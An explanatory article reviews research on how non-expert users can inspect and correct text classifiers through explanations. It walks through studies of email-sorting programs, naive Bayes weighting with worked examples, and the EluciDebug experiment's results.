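# Explaining and Debugging Classifiers with Feedback from Non-Expert Users

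## What does it mean for an ordinary user to debug a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each item, such as an email or a photograph, to one of a set of categories. Most classifiers learn their rules from examples, through machine learning, so no programmer wrote down why a given item is assigned to its category. Since the late 2000s, researchers in human–computer interaction have built classifiers that show people the reasons for a decision and let them correct those reasons as well as the decision itself. These classifiers are meant for end users, who use a system for their own purposes and have no training in machine learning.

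Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built an email program with two folders, "hockey" and "baseball", for an experiment in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. The program started with five messages in each folder and another 1,185 to sort, all taken from two internet newsgroups. The researchers chose two sports because words such as "player" and "team" appear in both, which makes the messages harder to sort.

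Suppose (the details are invented) that four of the five hockey messages happen to contain the word "Friday", while only one of the baseball messages does. In a new message, someone asks who is pitching on Friday and complains about the last inning. The program files the message under hockey.

### How the mistake comes about

The ten sorted messages are the program's training data, and each message's category is its label. The program uses the words in a message as evidence, and these words are called features. Each feature has a weight, which is how strongly it counts for one category over the other. In a simple classifier, a weight works much like betting odds. "Friday" counts four to one for hockey. If "inning" appears in three baseball messages and one hockey message, it counts three to one for baseball, or one to three for hockey. If the other words cancel out, the program multiplies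 4/1 by 1/3 and gets odds of four to three for hockey, a probability of about 57%.

"Friday" is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the category in the training data without being a valid reason for it. Larger systems can also rely on shortcuts. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of image classifiers that rely on watermarks. Such a classifier can be highly accurate in training but do badly on real pictures without the watermark, and standard tests do not easily expose the problem.

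To measure how well a classifier does overall, Kulesza and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two simpler measures. Suppose that 64 of the incoming messages are about hockey, and that the program puts 50 messages in the hockey folder, 40 of them rightly. Precision is the share of the filed messages that belong there, 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Recall is the share of all the hockey messages that the program found, 40 out of 64, or about 0.63. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

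F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is about 0.70. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A program that correctly filed one message under hockey and no others would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/64. Its F1 would be about 0.03, while the ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.51.

### Correcting the answer or correcting the reason

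The obvious response to the misfiled message is to drag it into the baseball folder. This is instance-level feedback, in which the user gives the right category for a whole item. The program adds the message to its training data, so "Friday" now appears in two baseball messages and "inning" in four. The odds shift to roughly two to one for baseball, and the message stays where the user put it. But "Friday" still counts about two to one for hockey. The user also could not choose which words the program learned from, so every other word in the message, including those in the sender's signature, now counts a little more for baseball.

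Kulesza and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an engineer named Alice, who wants mail from her colleague Bob to go to a sports folder when it mentions hockey and to a project folder when it concerns their work. She can label one of Bob's hockey messages "sports" but can only hope that the program learns from the topic and not the sender.

With feature-level feedback, the user tells the system which features should count, and how much. She removes "Friday" or raises the weight of "inning", and the change applies to every message at once. To make that correction, she needs an explanation that shows her "Friday" was the problem.

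A local explanation gives the reason for one prediction, for instance that a message was filed under hockey because "Friday" outweighed "inning". A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves in general, for instance by listing every word it uses with its weight. The hockey and baseball program offered both. Its global explanation was a bar chart of words, which showed that "canadian" was about twice as likely to occur in a hockey message as in a baseball message and that "player" was about equally likely in either. A user will usually notice a fault through a local explanation, since the misfiled message is in front of her, but she needs the global one to see what else the program relies on.

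An explanation of either sort can be unsound or incomplete. It is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the system's actual reasoning. Kulesza and colleagues give an example of each problem. Describing a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes the explanation less sound, because the description fits a different model. Showing only the ten most informative features of a model that has 10,000 makes it less complete.

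### The train, inspect, correct loop

A correction is more useful when the person who made it can see the result straight away, but the usual way of building a classifier doesn't allow this. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes machine-learning practitioners who were grouping protein structures for a team of biochemists. The practitioners would present a grouping at a meeting, where the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The practitioners would then adjust their settings before the next meeting. Eventually they grew frustrated enough to write algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

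In interactive machine learning, the system trains, a person inspects and corrects its output, and the system trains again. Amershi and colleagues distinguish it by three properties: the model updates immediately, each update changes only a particular aspect of the model, and the change is small. Someone with little or no knowledge of machine learning can therefore steer the model by trial and error.

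Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen brought the term "interactive machine learning" into human–computer interaction with *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), which described a cycle in which users train a classifier, view its classifications and correct them. Their tool, Crayons, was for people designing interfaces that respond to a camera. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen observed that most interface designers could not do this work because it required knowledge of image processing. With Crayons, designers could instead train a classifier by painting on a picture.

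One of their examples, reprinted in Knox's course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, is a skin detector. The designer paints a little on a picture of a hand to mark some pixels as skin and others as background. The first classifier roughly finds the hand but labels too much of it as background, so the designer marks more skin where it failed. The second classifier finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin. The designer corrects it once more, and the third result is usable.

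Fails and Olsen deliberately hid the features from the designer, who inspected only the output. Crayons had more than 150 features for every pixel, and its algorithm selected the three to fifteen that a given task needed. This approach suits images, because a designer can spot a wrongly coloured patch at a glance and label many pixels with one brushstroke. It suits email less well, because someone has to read each message to know whether it is in the right folder. Teso and colleagues argue more broadly that users in this kind of loop can infer the model's logic only roughly, from changes in its behaviour, so they struggle to predict which corrections would help. Later systems also showed users the reasons for the model's predictions.

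### Why call it debugging?

Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) used "debug" literally in *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*. They argued that what a mail sorter learns from one person's folders is a program and, like any program, may have bugs. The program is learned on that person's own computer after the specialists have finished their work, so she is the only one there to fix it.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) argue in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* that supplying more examples is a poor way for end users to correct a classifier. Gathering enough examples can take unrealistically long, and they may not fix the mistakes that bother the user most. For example, Alice's hockey season may end before she has enough email from Bob.

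Teaching a classifier follows a routine similar to programming. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) describes a programmer as inspecting, editing the code, compiling and testing, and a person teaching a classifier as inspecting, editing or adding knowledge (such as labels or features), training and testing.

Debugging a classifier first differs from debugging an ordinary program when the user tries to inspect it. A programmer can open the source code and look for the faulty line. The mail sorter has no line about Friday, only numbers that an algorithm computed from old messages. In their 2009 prototype, Kulesza and colleagues had users work with an explanation instead of code. They showed each word's weight as a bar that the user could drag up or down, and they rejected versions of the display that left out details, because the bars were the only form of the program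 a person could read. This is the idea behind explanatory debugging, in which the user corrects the system by editing its explanation. Explanatory interactive learning, a later framework, uses such corrections to retrain a model, often a neural network.

Editing a classifier is also less exact than editing code. A computer runs a programmer's new line as written, but a learning algorithm may mix the weight a user sets with its own. The 2009 team had tried an earlier method that did this, and they worried that the program appeared not to follow the user's instructions. They switched to naive Bayes, a simple technique that multiplies word probabilities much as in the Friday example, partly because it keeps the user's value almost unchanged.

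In an informal poll, Simard and colleagues asked dozens of software engineers whether they could program the game Tetris, and whether they could do it in a month. All said they could program it, and some wondered why it would take more than two days. A handful of machine-learning experts were much less sure that they could teach a machine, in a month, to recognise kitchen utensils as well as they could themselves. Image recognition has improved a lot since 2017, but I think the explanation Simard and colleagues give is still a good one. Engineers break Tetris into parts and debug each part separately, whereas a classifier trained in one piece has no parts that most people could isolate and repair.

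The user may also change her mind about what the program is for. Simard and colleagues imagine someone who labels web pages about gardening, at first including botanical gardens and later deciding to exclude them. Her earlier labels for those pages are now wrong, although they were right when she gave them. This resembles a client changing a program's specification, except that the user is both client and programmer, and the specification exists only in her head.

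### Who is the non-expert?

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) points out that labels like "layperson" and "end user" lump together people with very different needs. A doctor and a patient, for example, may both be end users of the same diagnostic tool. The paper distinguishes knowledge of machine learning, of the subject of the data, and of the setting in which people use the system, rather than placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. Each kind of knowledge may come from formal study, practice with tools, or lived experience.

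Users can help debug a classifier if they know its subject, even if they don't know machine learning. A hockey fan who has never heard of a classifier can see that "Friday" is irrelevant. She also knows that "stanley", one of the words in the hockey and baseball program, refers to the Stanley Cup. A machine-learning engineer who has never watched a game might delete it, thinking it was someone's first name.

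Most research on the subject is about people like the fan. Kulesza and colleagues turned away anyone who had gone beyond an introductory programming course, and they picked popular sports so that a large population could take part. Their results apply to people who know the topic but lack technical training, and there is no strong reason to extend them to people who lack both. "Non-expert" can also describe professionals. *Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications* (2023) uses a no-code tool for non-experts in a study of 27 user-experience practitioners, who design products for other people.

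Paid annotators are another group. In the industrial process that Simard and colleagues describe, the person who owns the problem writes guidelines and sends a large batch of items, perhaps 50,000, to others to label. An annotator's label is wrong if it doesn't follow the owner's guidelines, whereas Alice, though she can be careless, decides what belongs in her own folders.

The two groups also differ in patience. In active learning, the system chooses the items it asks a person to label, and the method has done well in applications where people are often paid to answer for long stretches. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people taught a robot that used active learning. The participants found the stream of questions annoying, and some reported losing track of what they were teaching.

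Participants in laboratory studies fall somewhere between annotators and owners. In the hockey and baseball experiment, people sorted strangers' messages into folders the researchers had chosen. In the 2009 study, pairs of students pretended to be co-workers at the energy company Enron and sorted mail that three real employees had once filed. Neither group would use the resulting classifier for their own mail.

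### Mental models and mental effort

To choose a good correction, a user needs some idea of what the program will do with it. Psychologists call this a mental model. It can be rough as long as it leads the user to the right predictions. Someone who knows that the program weighs words will look for the word that caused the message to be misfiled, but the error will baffle someone who thinks the program understands sport. People form mental models whether or not a system offers explanations, and Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier findings that flawed models often lead to misguided actions.

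Building the picture puts a cognitive load on the user, meaning a demand on her limited working memory. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas, 2019) reviews the theory of cognitive load, which comes from research on teaching. The theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the material itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how the material is presented. Understanding that "Friday" outweighed "inning" means holding two weights in mind together, and no layout can remove that intrinsic load. If the weights are in one window and the message in another, the user also has to remember words as she switches between them, an extraneous load that a better design would remove.

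Researchers mostly measure the effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a 1980s questionnaire that NASA credits to Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The original procedure weights the scales by how relevant each person finds them, while a common shorter version takes the plain average.

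Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, point out that the questionnaire was developed in aviation research to measure mental workload, which many authors wrongly treat as the same thing as cognitive load. Ratings also do not rise in even steps with the load, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more work than a score of 60. When Babaei and colleagues tested the questionnaire on a typical computer task, they found little evidence that it was sensitive to the differences that interface researchers care about. The hockey and baseball experiment used it, as do many studies of interfaces. When such a study finds no difference in workload between two designs, the questionnaire may have missed one.

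## What do untrained people want to tell a classifier that has made a mistake?

The hockey fan who removes "Friday" can make only the few corrections her program accepts. Without that limit, she might have said that days of the week never matter, or that "pitching" and "inning" together mean baseball. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues studied what people would say without such limits by giving them pens and paper instead of software.

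The researchers took 122 messages that one Enron employee had sorted into four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Thirteen students with no computer science background each looked through 40 sorted examples, then worked on printouts of other messages for three blocks of 15 minutes. Each printout showed the folder a program had predicted and the reasons for the prediction. The students could cross things out, write in the margins or move papers around the table, and they talked aloud while the researchers filmed them.

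### Which explanations made sense

The type of explanation changed from block to block. Rule-based explanations came from Ripper, a program that learns if–then rules. One rule put a message in Resume if it came from a particular colleague, and messages that fitted no rule went to Enron News. Keyword-based explanations came from naive Bayes and listed up to five words in the message that counted for the chosen folder and up to five that counted against it. For a chatty message filed under Personal, "love" and "god" counted for the folder, and "trader" and "book" counted against it. Similarity-based explanations, also drawn from naive Bayes, opened with "Wow!" and showed the earlier message that had contributed most to the prediction.

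Nine of the 13 students ranked the rules easiest to understand, three chose the keywords and one chose the similar messages. Stumpf and colleagues also tested understanding by asking the students to predict where the program would file a new message. Nearly everyone answered correctly for rules and keywords, but only four did for similar messages. The low score is not surprising, since one of those explanations described a message about travel expenses as "really similar" to a list of job openings because the two shared important words.

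Preferences were less lopsided. Seven students liked the rules best, and several enjoyed the informal "Wow!". Ripper was also more accurate than naive Bayes (75% versus 60%). Accuracy did not predict the students' ratings, but 13 people are too few to rule out an influence. No student commented favorably on the lists of words that counted against a folder.

### What the students asked for

The students offered 331 criticisms and suggestions, which the researchers sorted by the change each would require.

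| Kind of correction | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | Look for "changes" and "policy" in Enron News | 53% |
| Change a word's weight | Rank "payroll" above "year" | 12% |
| Read the text differently | Treat forms of the same word as one; look for typos | 10% |
| Combine words | Recognise a first and last name together | 5% |
| Use relations | File a reply with the message it answers | 4% |
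| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | Require equal numbers of words for and against | 16% |

Most of these suggestions concern single words, which suits a simple classifier. But the explanations the students saw mostly showed single words, and different formats prompted different kinds of suggestions. Keyword explanations prompted 69% of the suggestions about weights, and similarity explanations prompted 63% of those about combinations.

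The researchers also recorded what someone would need to know to make each suggestion. About 30% required knowledge of English, such as the difference between "resume" and "resumé". Another 36% drew on common sense, such as that "qualifications" is a likely word in a job application. Another 15% required knowledge of Enron, such as that Ken Lay was its chief executive. The remaining 19% were mostly too vague to trace to a source.

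Some criticism was aimed at the classifier when the fault lay in the explanation. One student complained that "points" was the only keyword linking two messages. Naive Bayes had used every word, but the display showed only the shared words with the highest weights. A program that acted on this complaint would have changed the classifier instead of the explanation.

### Putting the corrections into the classifier

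How much of this feedback a program can use depends on who supplies the background knowledge. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that Ripper or naive Bayes could use 27% of the suggestions without major changes. These suggestions concerned words, weights and combinations, and required only knowledge of English. Another 24% were similar but relied on common sense, so the program would need a source of it. If users supply the knowledge themselves by naming the word they have in mind, changes to words and weights alone cover 65% of the suggestions.

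Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, added that 65% to naive Bayes, using the corrections students had already given to the keyword and similarity explanations. One method treated each correction as a constraint on the classifier. If a student crossed out a word, the program dropped it. If a student wanted a word to count for more, its weight for that folder had to be positive, and it had to predict the folder better than the ten strongest words the student had not chosen. Within those limits, the program learned from the messages as usual.

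The researchers compared this with a classifier that learned only from the students' folder corrections. They tested both on 371 new messages that belonged in Personal or Enron News. The constraints lowered average accuracy by about 5 percentage points with the keyword feedback and 3 with the similarity feedback. Students often named words that the program already relied on, such as "enron" for Enron News. Some changed too few words to make a difference, and some constraints led the classifier to worse settings overall.

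A method called user co-training did better, although it follows the user's instructions less directly. It keeps a list of the words the user has picked for each folder and uses the lists to label more mail. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a student has picked "love" and "mom" for Personal. An unsorted message contains both words and none of those picked for Enron News. If naive Bayes gives Personal a probability of 0.6, the message scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for Personal and 0 for Enron News, a gap of 1.2. The program adds the ten messages with the widest gaps to its training data, as if the student had filed them, and trains again.

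With keyword feedback, co-training beat folder corrections alone for 11 of the 13 students, and average accuracy rose from about 64% to 77%. With similarity feedback, it helped only 7 of 12, which could easily be chance. Even the 77% is only slightly better than the 76% a program would have scored by putting every message in Personal, where 283 of the 371 test messages belonged. Most of the gain came from four students whose classifiers rose from 44% with folder corrections alone to between 71% and 81% with co-training.

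In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008), Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues tried co-training in a working email program. They recruited 43 students, but data corruption left logs from only 30. The students could add words, delete them or raise their weights, and the program then re-sorted the inbox. When the researchers tested the resulting classifiers on 1,051 other messages, combining word and folder corrections worked better than folder corrections alone for 60% of the students. Individual results ranged from a 45% improvement to a 47% decline.

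The program marked a message in red whenever its predicted folder changed. Twelve of the 43 students complained that one small edit could turn most of the inbox red, while 16 complained that the program learned too little from them. Stumpf and colleagues attributed these large changes to a lack of training data. One student's classifier sorted many messages about computer systems correctly after 50 training examples and almost none of them after 51.

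Students also wanted to say more than the controls allowed. They asked to use phrases (one suggested "love you baby") and rules, to lower a word's weight, and to specify where in an email a word had to appear.

### Asking why and getting stuck

The prototype with draggable bars, described earlier, was a different attempt to help people find the right correction. Kulesza and colleagues modelled it on the Whyline, a tool that lets programmers select something a program did and ask why. To avoid overlooking a question, they combined items such as messages, folders and words with every event that could affect them. They then removed combinations that were impossible, repetitive or irrelevant to debugging.

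Users could ask the nine remaining questions, including why a message would go to one folder, why it wouldn't go to another, why a word mattered to a folder, why so many messages had just turned red, and "Why can't I make this message go to Systems?" The program answered all nine in text and also used bars for three of them. A bar near "Required" meant that a word was common in a folder's messages, and a bar near "Forbidden" meant that it was rare. The researchers hoped the bars would show that naive Bayes also treats missing words as evidence, an idea that the students in the 2007 study had struggled with.

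Eleven pairs of students used the prototype for 40 minutes. The researchers counted a barrier each time a pair's conversation showed they were stuck or confused. The pairs met 29 barriers on average, nearly twice the number of messages they filed, and barriers were as common at the end of the session as at the start.

The most common difficulty, at 40% of all barriers, was choosing which word to change. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" but rejected each because it could just as well belong in another folder. In earlier research on novice programmers, this kind of barrier was less prominent than trouble using or understanding the tools. Kulesza and colleagues suggest the results differ because a programming language has a few constructs that each work differently, whereas their prototype had one simple construct, the bar, repeated for about 6,000 words.

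Another 28% of barriers concerned side effects. Participants could not predict how a change would affect other messages, or could not understand the effects it had. Much of this came from what the researchers call the popularity effect. If someone files a large batch of messages under Systems before turning to the other folders, the program has enough examples to recognize a wide range of Systems mail, but so few from the other folders that new messages must match them almost exactly. It therefore sends nearly everything to Systems. Even a sensible correction to a small folder can make this worse, because the program fits that folder more tightly to the few messages it has. Tidying one folder at a time, which is a natural way to work, brings the problem back with each folder.

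In 42% of their requests for information, participants wanted concrete advice on which word to change, how far to move it and what would happen next. They also often asked why the program was behaving as it was. The prototype did explain this, but participants complained that its text was much the same for every message.

It is hard to advise users on what to change. A program can calculate which weights would move a given message into the right folder, but countless combinations would do so, and the calculation does not show which of them would also sort future mail correctly. Kulesza and colleagues considered hiding words that have little effect on the current prediction. That would shorten the user's search, but it would also hide part of the classifier's logic and might remove a rare word that the user knows to be decisive.

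### Did women and men debug differently?

In the same study, the six female pairs met an average of 33 barriers and the five male pairs met 24, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for barriers in choosing words, where the female pairs averaged 14 and the male pairs 9. Women also began with lower self-efficacy (confidence that they would succeed at the task), and people with lower self-efficacy met more barriers. Kulesza and colleagues connect the results to a theory that women tend to process information comprehensively and men more selectively. The female pairs worked with a wider range of words, while the male pairs filed more messages, about 20 compared with 13.

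These figures are weak evidence that women found the task harder. With only 11 pairs, one or two unusual pairs could shift an average considerably, and pairs who examine more words have more occasions to hesitate aloud. The evidence for a difference in working style is somewhat better. In Stumpf and colleagues' 2008 test of the email program, women added about 50 keywords on average and men about 26, although they did not differ significantly in how many keywords they deleted or how many weights they changed.

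### When the program accepts more

In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues again asked what people would say if nothing constrained them. They chose a task that social scientists often do by hand, labelling the segments of a transcript. The transcript recorded people fixing spreadsheets, and each segment showed someone seeking, gaining or losing information, or doing none of these. Nine psychology and human–computer interaction students corrected labels they believed a computer had assigned. A researcher had actually assigned them, and the team had then changed 30% at random.

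The students saw no explanations for the first 30 minutes, so a display of keywords could not steer them towards single words, as it may have done in 2007. They talked more about combinations of words than about single words. One student called "Why does" a key phrase for spotting someone seeking information. The students referred 44 times to relationships between words or segments, such as one segment continuing another. In 34 cases they argued by elimination, choosing "none" because no other label fitted.

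Yet when the researchers asked how the computer made its decisions, almost all the students said that it looked for single keywords. They evidently thought the program did less than the task required. After 20 minutes with explanations, seven of the nine realised that it also used the order of segments.

The researchers then built AutoCoder, which accepted many of these corrections. Users could highlight a phrase, a punctuation mark or words that were not next to each other, even across adjacent segments. For instance, they could tell AutoCoder that a question mark followed by "OK" in the next segment usually meant that someone had gained information. AutoCoder turned the combination into a new feature with a high weight. The researchers did not have time to add reasoning by elimination.

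Seventy-four people with no experience of machine learning each tried two of four versions of the program. All four versions accepted the richer corrections and showed the program's main reasons. One also explained the program's logic in more detail, including the role of missing words. Another showed more about its output, with a pie chart of its confidence in each label and a bar comparing how often the user and the program had used each label. A third had both additions, and the fourth had neither.

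Richer corrections improved the classifier significantly over one trained on label corrections alone in only one of the four versions, the one with extra information about output. F1 scores in that version rose by 18% on average, with individual changes between −33% and +204%. Participants may have needed to see what their richer corrections did, but that would not explain why the version with both sets of extras made no significant difference. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that version had too much on the screen.

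The new displays also influenced people in unintended ways. One participant admitted to "an internal drive to want to teach the computer to be equal", and so tended to favour some labels over others.

### What a simple model can't take in

Because naive Bayes weighs each word separately, it can use a phrase only if someone adds that phrase as a feature. Adding every possible phrase automatically would give the classifier too many irrelevant features, so it makes sense to let users name the few phrases that matter, as AutoCoder did.

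Relations pose a harder problem because the evidence may lie outside the message. One student in the 2007 study said that a message belonged in Enron News because it came from the company's chairman. To use that reason, a program would need job titles as well as the text. Another student observed that "policy" would come up a lot in business talk. A program can give more weight to that one word, but the student was thinking of a whole family of related words, so the next message about procedures or compliance will need another correction.

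More recent systems let people give such reasons in their own words. *Clarify* (2024) presents a system in which non-experts correct an image classifier's misconceptions by describing a concept in ordinary language. *Talking Back* (2025) argues that large language models could let users explain their criticisms freely and introduce ideas that the system did not already represent. It argues that the main difficulty is getting those explanations into the system's memory and learning process. Some research on classifiers still uses the older form of correction. In an experiment reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), participants corrected a text classifier's explanation by clicking on words to change which ones it highlighted.

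## How does explanatory debugging work, and did it help in its main test?

Kulesza and colleagues proposed explanatory debugging in 2010 as a two-way exchange in which the program explains a prediction and the user explains her corrections back to it. They gave no general principles for designing such an exchange. In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues supplied seven principles and built EluciDebug, the email program with the hockey and baseball folders, to follow them. Teso and colleagues describe explanatory debugging as the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive machine learning.

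Three of the principles concern the explanation, which should be sound and complete without overwhelming the user. The other four concern the correction. The user should be able to act on the explanation directly and undo her changes. The program should always honour her feedback and show her the effect of each change, even a small one.

### What EluciDebug shows

A person who selects a message in EluciDebug sees why the program chose its folder. A word cloud at the top shows which of the program's features occur in the message, with hockey words in blue and baseball words in green. Larger words count more strongly for their folder. Below the cloud, a bar graph compares the number of messages in each folder, because the program is more likely to choose the fuller one. At the bottom, the display combines the words and the folder sizes into a degree of certainty.

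Kulesza and colleagues suggest checking whether an explanation is sound by going through the model's formula and asking how accurately the explanation covers each term. The display passes this check because only words and folder sizes affect a prediction. A user can hover over a word to see a note explaining that the word's size depends on how often it appeared in each folder and on any adjustment she has made.

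A display about one message can't be complete because it leaves out every word the message doesn't contain. EluciDebug therefore also has the Important words bar chart described earlier, with a pair of bars for every word the classifier uses. The list of messages shows the program's confidence in each prediction. When the user types a new word, another panel shows how many messages contain it before she decides whether to add it, since a word she thought decisive might occur in only two messages.

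Completeness conflicts with the aim of not overwhelming people. In the earlier prototype, which had about 6,000 draggable bars, the most common difficulty was choosing a word to change. Kulesza and colleagues made the classifier smaller instead of hiding most of the words. They wanted it to use at most 50 words, then found in a trial that its F1 score was no better with 50 than with ten. EluciDebug therefore starts with ten words, and users can add or remove as many as they like.

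The program picks the ten words by information gain, which measures how much a word reduces uncertainty about the folder. With five messages in each folder, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Suppose again that "Friday" occurs in four of the five hockey messages and one of the five baseball messages. Knowing whether a message contains "Friday" leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is about 0.28. "Puck" would have the same gain if it occurred in the same number of messages in each folder, so the program can't distinguish a shortcut from a good clue with so few messages.

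### What the user can change

The user corrects the program in the Important words display by adding a word, removing one, or dragging a bar up or down to change how much a word counts. Kulesza and colleagues wanted users to make corrections in the explanation itself because people tend to ignore explanations when they can't see the benefit of reading them. This design also saves the user from having to apply what she learned in one part of the screen to another.

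EluciDebug only partly achieves this. A user will probably first notice "Friday" in the word cloud beside the misfiled message, but she can't edit the cloud and has to find the word again among the bars. The researchers considered letting people drag a word in the cloud outwards to make it count for more, but they did not build this and left open whether it would help.

Users can reverse any number of changes to the words with an undo button. Corrections can make a classifier worse, as they did for some people who used AutoCoder, and users may experiment more freely if they know they can undo them.

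The principle of honouring feedback draws on a study of learning thermostats by Yang and Newman, which found that people stopped giving feedback to a system that seemed to disregard it. How to honour feedback is not always obvious, because a new label may contradict an old one, or a user may give a word a high weight and then file messages that suggest a low one. EluciDebug adds each new label to the training data and treats old and new labels alike. The weights users set are harder to honour, because new labels can gradually overwhelm their effect.

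The program shows green arrows for increases and red arrows for decreases beside each prediction's confidence and each folder's message count. Hovering over an arrow might bring up "Confidence increased by 9%". A grey background marks any message whose predicted folder has just changed. Without the arrows, a user whose sensible correction moved no messages would see no sign that it had worked.

### From a dragged bar to a probability

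These principles limit the choice of classifier. It has to respond to a correction immediately, and it has to be simple enough to explain in full. Kulesza and colleagues chose multinomial naive Bayes, a version of naive Bayes that counts every occurrence of a word, and left open whether other models could meet the same conditions. The program calculates the probability of each folder, given the message, and picks the folder with the higher one:

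P(folder | message) = P(folder) × P(message | folder) / P(message)

P(folder) is the share of the training messages that are in that folder. P(message) is the same for both folders, so it doesn't affect which one wins. The remaining term comes from multiplying together the probabilities of the words:

P(message | folder) = P(word 1 | folder)^f₁ × P(word 2 | folder)^f₂ × …

Here f₁ is the number of times word 1 occurs in the message. If a word is twice as probable in hockey messages as in baseball messages, one occurrence favors hockey two to one, and two occurrences favor it four to one. A word's size in the cloud comes from this ratio. A word that doesn't occur in the message has an exponent of zero, so it doesn't affect the product. Users therefore don't have to understand that missing words can count as evidence, an idea that confused students in the 2007 study.

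The program estimates each word's probability from the messages already in the folder:

P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of all p + sum of all F)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. The program adds a pseudo-count p, normally one imaginary occurrence per word, to the real count. Without it, a word that had never appeared in the hockey folder would have a probability of zero, and a single occurrence in a new message would rule out hockey whatever else the message contained.

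In an invented example, the classifier uses ten words, which together occur 40 times in the hockey folder. "Goalie" accounts for three of those occurrences, so its probability is (1 + 3) / (10 + 40) = 0.08.

The user thinks "goalie" should count for more and drags its hockey bar to twice the height. EluciDebug finds the pseudo-count that makes the probability 0.16. The other nine pseudo-counts still add up to nine, so it solves:

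(p + 3) / (9 + p + 40) = 0.16

The program adds about 5.76 occurrences of "goalie" to the three real ones in the hockey folder, so it now treats the word as if it had occurred there nearly nine times.

To see the effect on a prediction, suppose that the ten words also occur 40 times in total in the baseball folder, where "goalie" occurs once and "inning" twice. "Inning" never occurs in the hockey folder. For baseball, the probabilities are 2/50 = 0.04 for "goalie" and 3/50 = 0.06 for "inning". For hockey, the probability of "inning" is 1/50 = 0.02. The folders are the same size, and a new message contains "goalie" and "inning" once each.

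| | Hockey | Baseball | Probability of hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drag | 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.00080 | 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.00120 | 40% |
| After the drag | 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.018 = 0.00146 | 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.00120 | 55% |

The message moves to the hockey folder. The correction also lowers the hockey probability of "inning" from 0.020 to about 0.018, although the user did not adjust that word. The words in a folder share the same denominator, so raising one lowers each of the other nine by about 9%.

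Suppose the user files more messages and every count in the hockey folder triples, so that "goalie" has occurred nine times out of 120. If its pseudo-count stayed at 5.76, its probability would be (5.76 + 9) / (14.76 + 120), or about 0.11, which is below the 0.16 she asked for. Her instruction would have less effect with every message she filed.

EluciDebug prevents this by rescaling the pseudo-counts in proportion to the real counts. When the real counts triple, the pseudo-count for "goalie" rises to about 17.3 and the sum of the pseudo-counts to about 44.3. The probability is then (17.3 + 9) / (44.3 + 120), which is 0.16 again.

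The program can still learn from new messages. With the proportions fixed, the formula amounts to multiplying a word's actual share of the folder by a constant, here about 2.13. "Goalie" made up 3/40 of the counted words, or 0.075, so its probability was 0.075 × 2.13 = 0.16. If the folder's word total tripled but none of the new messages mentioned goalies, the share would drop to 3/120 and the probability to about 0.05, still roughly double the share.

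The rule doesn't cover the case where a user adds a word that has never occurred in a folder, because the word's real count is zero and there is no proportion to preserve. This must have come up often in the experiment, since people added dozens of words to a classifier that had learned from only ten messages.

### The experiment

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people, 50 men and 27 women, from the local community and university. Forty of them, the explanation group, used the full version of EluciDebug. The other 37, the label-only group, used a version with no explanations and no way to correct words, so they could only read and file messages. A researcher showed participants how to operate the program but not how it made predictions. Participants practised for three minutes on messages about outer space and medicine, then had 30 minutes to make the hockey and baseball predictions as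 accurate as they could.

The ten sorted messages gave the program little to learn from, but the label-only group had many more to sort. The researchers wanted to compare their approach with labelling under conditions where labelling could be expected to work.

| Average per person | Label-only group | Explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| Messages viewed | 296 | 151 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
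| Words added, removed or adjusted | 0 | 61 |
| F1 score of the program as used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with all words, trained on labels alone | 0.94 | 0.87 |

In actual use, the explanation group ended with better classifiers while viewing half as many messages and labelling about a quarter as many. On average, they added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. The removed words included 7.4 of the program's original ten, so they evidently thought most of what it had picked up from ten messages was irrelevant.

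The researchers also divided each person's improvement in F1 by the number of corrections they made. The average gain per correction was 0.34% in the explanation group and 0.16% in the label-only group. These figures are the basis for the paper's claim that explanatory debugging was up to twice as efficient. However, this measure favours people who make fewer corrections, because a classifier usually improves fastest at the beginning. When the groups are compared after equal numbers of corrections, which avoids this problem, the label-only group is never ahead.

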